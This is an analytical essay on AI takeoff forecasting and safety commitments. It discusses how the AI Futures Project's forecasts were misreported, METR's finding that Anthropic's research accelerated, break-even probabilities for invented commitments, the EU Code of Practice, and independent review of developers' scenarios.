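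In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had postponed its prediction. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistakes in this coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several outlets compared the old mode (the year the group had considered most likely) with the output of a new model that used median values for its inputs, which made the change look larger than it was. Some also attributed the date on the group's website to Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when it was based on Lifland's assumptions. The group accepts some responsibility because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

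The medians themselves show how little the title revealed about the writers' views.

| Median year for AGI | January 2024, when drafting began | April 2025, at publication | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2038 | 2031 | Start of 2035 |

When Lifland and Kokotajlo began writing AI 2027, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2038. By publication, his median had moved seven years earlier and Kokotajlo's had moved one year later. Between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. A reader who mistook 2027 for their forecast at publication and compared it with the latest medians would think the forecast had moved by about four years or eight, depending on whose median they used.

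A mistake this large could change a developer's plans. A company that had planned its security around 2027 as the expected date might read about the delay and postpone the work by as many years. But the writers' reasons for urgency had changed much less than the headlines suggested, because they had always thought that AGI might arrive soon and that nobody could say when.

The detail also made the story hard to keep up to date. Lifland told AXRP that the writers could adjust figures for computing power fairly easily, but that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as slow, would have meant a lot of rewriting. They made few such changes, even though Kokotajlo's own median had moved by the time they published.

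They wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They thought the ending in which the race continues was more likely, but presenting two endings side by side can suggest equal odds, for the reason that Fox and Clemen found.

### How an illustration becomes an estimate

Individual numbers can change meaning just as whole scenarios can. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed that independent assessors should limit the risk each AI company may take. To illustrate such a limit, they imagined assessors who expected a full-speed takeoff to last a year and a half, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. These imagined assessors put the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent without the limit and about 40 percent with it.

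The writers introduced the year and a half and the 75 percent "for the sake of example", straight after saying that they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed and about how hard alignment would be. Those numbers are therefore illustrations, not the group's estimates. The same post does include some estimates. The writers say that the United States seems to be four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped.

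The economist Li Gan has since built several models around the example. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan writes that the AI Futures Project "estimates" a takeoff of 1.5 years. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan calls the source a worked example and its numbers judgements, so a careful reader could tell that the figure is illustrative. Someone who quoted only the sentence with "estimates" would present it as a finding.

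*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on verifying restraint between countries, handles its numbers better. Gan writes that the 18 months and the 75 percent describe a scenario and "are not estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk". A table marks each input as a target taken from elsewhere, an assumption, or a value fitted to make the model match its targets.

Gan examines how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI research. Their supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed its research would make faster progress the later it started. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but fewer than 6 months after two years. Its rival would have to monitor it more and more closely to discover a breach in time. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost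 more than the agreement was worth to either country.

The precision of that result is misleading, but the illustrative takeoff is not the main reason. Gan reran the model with other values.

| What changes | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 months |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

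Doubling the length of the takeoff hardly matters, but the cost of monitoring determines whether an agreement is possible. Gan chose that cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control.

The 75 percent figure matters more. In the runs shown in the table, the countries' fears are separate inputs that Gan chose. When the model uses the scenario's own risks instead, an agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, because before then a race looks so dangerous that the leading country's threat to restart isn't believable. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the agreement can last only a few days. A reader who mistakes the 75 percent for an estimate will therefore be misled about some of Gan's conclusions but hardly at all about others.

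Calculation can also make rough numbers look exact. In Gan's table, 81.49 percent of the trailing country's initial progress comes from copying the leader. The model calculates this figure from a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. A simpler version of the calculation gives 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

The group has also published forecasts for the length of this takeoff. Gan reports that their medians run from 9 to 18 months, and that each forecast gives a 10 percent chance of a takeoff longer than a certain length, which ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years depending on the forecast. Eighteen months is therefore at the slow end of the medians, and as a single illustrative figure it leaves out the chance of a takeoff lasting many years. The 18 months in the original post and in two of Gan's papers is one example repeated,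 not three sources that agree.

### The argument over climate probabilities

Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future emissions, described them as equally sound and gave none a probability. Combined with the uncertainty in climate models, the scenarios implied warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100.

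In *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers need to know whether warming of 5.8°C is a serious prospect or a remote one, and that if the experts don't say, people who know less will guess. He showed how much such guesses could vary by giving equal weight to every combination of six scenarios and a set of climate models. With one set of models, the chance of warming by more than 3.5°C was 23 percent, and with another it was 39 percent. He wanted the experts to state their subjective probabilities and explain how confident they were in them.

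Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations or experiments, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. Emissions also depend on choices people haven't made yet, including some they may make because of the scenarios. Assigning probabilities would suggest knowledge nobody has, and readers might then concentrate on the most likely future and ignore the others.

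Schneider's prediction about guessing came true the same year, when Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 percent chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C. They stated this assumption, but their probabilities came from the number of scenarios of each kind, which the researchers who wrote the scenarios had never meant as a measure of likelihood.

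Granger Morgan and David Keith reviewed the evidence in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). Past forecasts of energy use had often been badly wrong, and experts had regularly given ranges that were too narrow. Drawing on research into detail and imagination, they argued that a few elaborate storylines would make this worse, because readers would overrate those stories and overlook the many other routes to the same emissions. They also pointed out that asking for the probability of a single storyline makes little sense, because any exact path has almost no chance of happening, while a range of outcomes, such as emissions above a certain level, can have a meaningful probability.

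This is persuasive, and it answers part of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection. For AI, a tester should ask how likely the takeoff speed is to exceed 8, above which the invented Version B is no longer sure to work, rather than how likely it is to be exactly 12. Their point about human choice also applies to only part of the problem. Developers choose whether to slow down, and their choice may depend on what they read, but whether each improvement in AI software makes the next one easier or harder to find is largely a fact about the world that nobody knows yet. Experts can leave the choice out by giving the probability of a speed above 8 on the condition that no developer slows down.

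Sarma and colleagues prefer planning for plausible and demanding scenarios to debating precise probabilities. They point out that a 20 percent forecast tells a decision-maker little about whether a particular action would change the odds. That is a good argument for the conditional forecasts they recommend, but a weak one against probabilities. Calling one scenario plausible and another not is itself a judgement about probability, because it requires some threshold for how likely a scenario must be.

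Without a number, people can interpret the same description of likelihood very differently. In 1951, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

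People who favour probabilities often argue that nobody can avoid them, because choosing a commitment reveals what the chooser must believe. Suppose a stall has a 25 percent chance. In the invented loss table, Version B then has a lower expected loss than Version C as long as the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 34 percent. At 34 percent, both have an expected loss of about 30.5. A developer that chooses Version B and says it has no view about fast takeoffs is acting as if it thinks their chance is below about 34 percent.

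Justifying Version A requires stronger beliefs. If the stall and slow scenarios are as likely as each other, and so are the medium and fast ones, Version A has a lower expected loss than Version B only when the medium and fast scenarios each have a probability below about 8 percent. A developer that adopted Version A because nobody can predict takeoff would in practice be betting at more than five to one that neither the medium nor the fast scenario will happen.

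These calculations are useful, but the general claim is too strong. In another invented case with two scenarios, one commitment loses 0 in the first and 10 in the second, another loses 10 and 0, and a compromise loses 6 in both. Whatever the probabilities, one of the first two commitments has an expected loss of 5 or less, so the compromise never has the lowest expected loss. Yet it has the smallest maximum loss and the smallest maximum regret, and a cautious person might well prefer it because they dislike large losses, not because they believe one scenario is more likely.

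Tossing a coin between the other two commitments gives an expected loss of 5 in either scenario, so the compromise is a mistake if the developer only wants the lowest expected loss. But a developer that publishes one commitment and faces one takeoff could still lose 10, so it may have reason to prefer the compromise. If we assume that a developer wants the lowest expected loss, we can work out which probabilities, if any, would justify its choice, but we can't conclude that the developer believes them.

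The break-even figures also depend on made-up losses. If Version B's loss in a fast takeoff were 90 instead of 70, the limit would fall from 34 percent to 26 percent. A manager who wanted Version B could pick a probability of 20 percent, quote it to the board, and later find it in another company's report as an estimate. This nearly happened to the AI Futures Project's 18 months, and it is the best argument for Grübler and Nakicenovic's caution.

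Refusing to give any number doesn't prevent this, because readers will supply their own, as Wigley and Raper did. A range is harder to misuse than a single figure, and it is often enough to make a decision. If the probability of a stall is still 25 percent and the slow and medium scenarios split the rest equally, someone who puts a fast takeoff at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 25 percent should both choose Version B, so they can act without settling their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 40 percent should choose Version C, so the other two do need to settle their disagreement with that person.

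## Linking scenarios to evidence and revising the commitment

A developer can use likelihoods without assigning an exact probability to any scenario. For most choices, it only has to judge whether the probability of a fast takeoff is above or below the threshold at which a different commitment becomes better. If new evidence changes that judgement, the developer has a reason to revise its commitment.

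### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the probability of a scenario at which two options are equally good. In the invented loss table, Version B (monthly tests, with most of the security prepared in advance) has a loss of 70 in the fast scenario and 10 in each of the other three. Version C (monthly tests, with a stop in training until the security is ready) has a loss of 2 in the stall and 40 everywhere else. Let *p* be the probability of the fast scenario, and suppose the other three are equally likely, so that each has a probability of (1 − *p*) ÷ 3. The expected losses are then

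Version B: 70p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 60p

Version C: 40p + (2 + 40 + 40)(1 − p) ÷ 3 ≈ 27.3 + 12.7p

Versions B and C have equal expected losses when 47.3*p* = 17.3, so the break-even probability is about 37 percent. Version B has the lower expected loss when *p* is below that figure, and Version C does when *p* is above it. Version A is worse than Version B for every value of *p*.

The result also depends on how likely a stall is. If its probability is *q*, the break-even probability of a fast takeoff is

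p = (30 − 38q) ÷ 60

This gives 50 percent if a stall is impossible, 34 percent if *q* is 25 percent, and 18 percent if *q* is 50 percent. Version C has little downside in a stall, so evidence against a stall is by itself a reason to prefer Version B. However, the same evidence will usually also make a fast takeoff more likely.

### Signposts and updating

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that makes one scenario more or less likely relative to the others. *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposed attaching clusters of forecasting questions to scenarios. Scenarios describe distant futures, and it may take years to find out which was closest. Forecasters do best on narrow questions about the near future, but a single answer may give a planner little information. Scoblic and Tetlock would identify what should happen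 soon if the world is heading towards a given scenario, turn those events into questions with clear answers, and have people forecast them.

For the invented fast scenario, one question might be whether, by June 2027, a leading developer's models will be improving at more than three times the 2025 pace on an index the developer names today. Naming the index today matters because people can usually explain afterwards why their favourite scenario predicted a surprising result.

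Suppose the developer gives the fast scenario a probability of 10 percent and each of the others 30 percent. It then makes an observation that is six times as likely in the fast scenario as in each of the others. The calculation is easiest with odds:

new odds = old odds × 6

The old odds were 10 to 90, so the new odds are 60 to 90. The probability of the fast scenario rises to 60 ÷ 150, or 40 percent, and each of the others falls to 20 percent. Version B's expected loss rises from 16 to 34 and Version C's from 28.6 to 32.4, so Version C is now the better choice.

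It is only slightly better than Version B. If the observation had been five times as likely in the fast scenario, that scenario's probability would have risen to 36 percent, and Version B would still have been the choice. The developer therefore has to defend the claim that the observation is more than about 5.2 times as likely in the fast scenario, but not the exact figure of six.

The developer also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it heard about the observation from two newspapers and multiplied by six each time, it would arrive at 80 percent.

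### Which signposts can developers measure?

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and for the effects of that automation. They argue that most existing evidence comes from benchmarks, which focus on software engineering and may not reflect real work. Several of their metrics could serve as indicators of takeoff.

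| Metric | What would suggest a faster takeoff | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Better results at choosing experiments as well as coding them | Companies, fairly easily |
| Staff surveys | Reported gains in productivity that keep growing | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design |
| Researchers' time | Less time spent writing code and running experiments | Companies, with more effort |
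| Number of researchers | Faster progress without faster hiring | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
| Use of computing power | A growing share for AI agents that do research | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
| Capital share of research spending | Money moving from salaries to computing | Companies, which could report it to governments in confidence |

Each of these metrics could change for reasons unrelated to takeoff. For example, the capital share rises when chips become more expensive, and a company short of money may stop hiring. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together. They also want companies to compare automation in safety research with automation in capabilities research, because safety may be harder to speed up when it is harder to measure. In the invented example, that comparison would show whether AI was likely to shorten the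 6 months of security work.

Survey answers are hard to interpret. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspected that even these estimates might be too high.

Task length, the most famous measure of AI progress, has a different problem. The AI Futures Project used to predict when coding would be automated from METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also use AI companies' revenue.

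A clear acceleration may not mean that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a technique can speed up progress once without starting a loop of self-improvement. A signpost for takeoff therefore has to include some evidence of what caused the acceleration.

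### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct attempt so far to measure both how fast a developer's models are improving and why. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's researchers conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal analyses, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length.

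The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making about two years of its earlier progress per year.

METR looked for the cause of the acceleration mainly by ruling out alternatives, such as faster growth in training compute. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, though staff said AI mostly assists them and seldom does research on its own. METR guessed that AI accounts for around 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this because its view of the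 possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which could explain the lower figure.

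Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

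The study shows that public signposts can lag. The published documentation for one of Anthropic's models gave an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. A tester who watches only released models may not notice an acceleration until months after it starts, and the developer in the invented fast scenario has only two months.

### Forecasts after the assessment

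Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI itself had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. That is about the result of crediting AI with 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was below 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of the group's model.

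All the forecasters in the group now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can automate all AI research, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

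The group used several methods to estimate when the automated researcher would arrive. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The group also kept only those runs of its existing model in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs is February 2027. Keeping only the runs that match an observation is a standard way to update a simulation, but this speed-up was unlikely under the model, so the estimate relies on few runs. The model may also be wrong about how AI research works, in which case those runs are a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked into why its model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

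Cotra thinks the finding matters even more than it seems to. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that overall progress depends on computing power and better algorithms. If computing power kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their speed would have to rise by roughly the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she estimates that researchers would have had to work 4 to 9 times as fast at first, and perhaps 10 times as fast by now, because several months of faster progress have used up some of the easier discoveries. This is close to the factor of 12 that staff reported, but METR had little confidence in that number, and the squaring depends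 on a simple assumption about how labour and experiments combine. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the removed evidence.

Her argument suggests that the rate of progress, as a multiple of its old rate, is a useful indicator. If discoveries keep getting harder, AI has to help more and more just to keep that multiple at 2. A multiple still near 2 in a year would then show that AI's contribution had kept growing, and a multiple of 4 would show that it had grown much faster than the difficulty.

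Other forecasters are unconvinced. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. From June to October, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, the same weakness METR identified in its own index. But Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so this evidence cannot show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

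OpenAI's research is a more direct challenge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's, even though many employees used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Both results could be right if Anthropic has automated more of its research, or if its earlier progress was unusually slow. The results could also differ because the metric is unreliable. Anthropic's doubling is therefore weaker evidence for other developers than it first appears.

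Whether the world is ahead of or behind a scenario can depend on the measure, as it already has for AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised this to about 75 percent. In November, the same group put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Someone could therefore have picked a figure to support either an alarming or a comforting conclusion.

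### What this evidence does to the invented scenarios

METR's finding counts against the stall and slow scenarios. It is much weaker evidence on whether the medium or fast scenario is more likely, because developers would pass through a speed of 2 on the way to either 4 or 12.

Suppose the developer again starts with a probability of 10 percent for the fast scenario and 30 percent for each of the others, and judges METR's finding three times as likely in the medium and fast scenarios as in the stall and slow ones. The medium scenario then rises to 50 percent, and each of the other three is at about 17 percent.

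| Invented commitment | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 29.5 | 47.5 |
| Version B | 16 | 20 |
| Version C | 28.6 | 33.7 |

The case for replacing Version A with Version B is now much stronger, but the evidence does not justify Version C. Justifying Version C would require an observation that is much more likely in the fast scenario than in the medium one, such as a jump from 2 to 4 within a few months. The factor of three is invented, and someone who gives more weight to OpenAI's result would choose a smaller one, but Version B would still rank first even with a factor of one.

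The range in METR's estimate leads to the same choice. With the invented gap of 2 years, Version A is guaranteed to work at speeds up to about 2.7. That guarantee covers METR's central figure of 2 but not a speed of 3, which would not have surprised METR. Version B works at speeds up to 8.

METR's study was the biggest single reason for the AI Futures Project's forecast, so treating the two as independent signposts would count METR's evidence twice. thezvi argues that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. Version B does fairly well by that standard.

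### Turning a finding into a changed commitment

The invented developer adopts Version B, but it can be a month late in the fast scenario. Setting the threshold earlier would fix this. Version B's longest delay is 3 months, or a quarter of a year, so the formula used for Version A gives

12 × 0.25 − 2 = 1 year of progress at the 2025 pace

For Version A, the answer was 7 years. Preparing the security in advance makes an earlier threshold practical, because it leaves the developer much less to do after crossing it. If progress speeds up only after the original threshold, moving the threshold one month of progress earlier would be enough. METR's finding is a reason not to assume this, since Anthropic's progress may have sped up before it reached its own threshold.

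The revised promise also needs a rule for unclear results. Anthropic's threshold is AI speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In August, the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In November, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company said in its stock market filing only that it might do so imminently.

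A developer that has to act only when its central estimate reaches 2 doesn't have to do anything at 1.97. If it has to act whenever it can't rule out 2, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would trigger action at once. The stricter rule will sometimes cause unnecessary work, so the action it requires should be modest. The invented developer could finish its remaining 2 months of security work after an unclear result and reserve any stop in training for a clear one. It could also give itself, say, 14 days to decide whether a result is clear. Such a rule may still be needed even if tests improve. The title of METR's 20 November capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

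The developer could also set dates for reviewing the promise. Yearly reviews may be reasonable at a speed of 1, but at a speed of 2 they allow two years of progress between reviews, which is the whole invented gap between the threshold and the harm level. The developer could promise a review every three months, and an extra one within two weeks of any signpost being reached.

The developer should publish the scenarios it used and those it rejected, with its reasons. It should also publish the losses, the break-even probabilities and the signposts, including what has happened to each signpost since the last review. Readers could then see whether the developer changed its commitment because of evidence or changed its scenarios to protect the commitment.

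### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers in Europe are already expected to do some of this. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it must identify the severe risks their models pose and write suitable scenarios for each, though they decide how many and in how much detail. They then use the scenarios to model the risk and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

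Signatories also divide each risk into tiers, which work much like thresholds, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They have to estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. Signatories have to explain their assumptions and how uncertain they are about the estimate. This is close to attaching a forecast to a commitment, and few of the voluntary policies contain anything like it.

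But the Code doesn't require takeoff scenarios. A scenario in which a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon would satisfy it, even if the scenario didn't cover how fast models improve. A signatory also doesn't have to estimate how long it would have between reaching a tier and the harm becoming possible, so it could accurately estimate when it will reach the tier and still promise safeguards that would take too long to put in place.

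Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. A finding like METR's would arguably be such a reason, though the company judges that first. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore never find out which scenarios a company left out.

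### Who chooses the scenarios?

A developer that writes its own scenarios can make sure its policy passes without lying. It could test speeds only up to 8, which Version B can handle, and call anything faster speculative. It could choose signposts that are unlikely to be reached, or decide how strong a piece of evidence is after seeing which commitment the answer would favour. People inside the company may do all of this in good faith, because they believe in the policy and know what the company would lose by changing it.

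As a safeguard, the developer could publish its commitment first and then ask an outside reviewer to test it with scenarios the developer hasn't seen. The developer could still object that a scenario was impossible, but it would have to do so in public. A government or standards body could also give every developer the same few scenarios, which would make the results comparable. Developers might then design their commitments to pass those scenarios, so the reviewer should add new ones each year.

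Reviewers can find problems that a company has missed or played down. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, because the staff survey was too weak and the argument overlooked a scenario in which AI greatly speeds up research before fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, which outsiders could not have known without access to the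 private version.

However, METR depended on Anthropic for that access. Mother Jones reports that one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR would now require someone in that position to withdraw, and it takes no money from AI companies. But a company that dislikes a review can still refuse access for the next one. A legal right of access would make reviewers less dependent on the company's goodwill.

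Secrecy is harder to settle. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the missing evidence makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable for training methods but hardly applies to scenarios, which can describe a speed and a date without revealing how anyone would reach them. A developer could give governments the sensitive figures in confidence, as Chan and colleagues suggest, and tell the public which scenarios it tested and what its promise achieved in each.

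The reviewer should look especially closely at the rejected scenarios. If the developer dropped a scenario because it seemed unlikely, the developer should state its estimated probability alongside the break-even probability. The low probability of a fast takeoff is a defensible reason for choosing Version B over Version C if the developer's estimate is 5 percent, but not if it is 45 percent.
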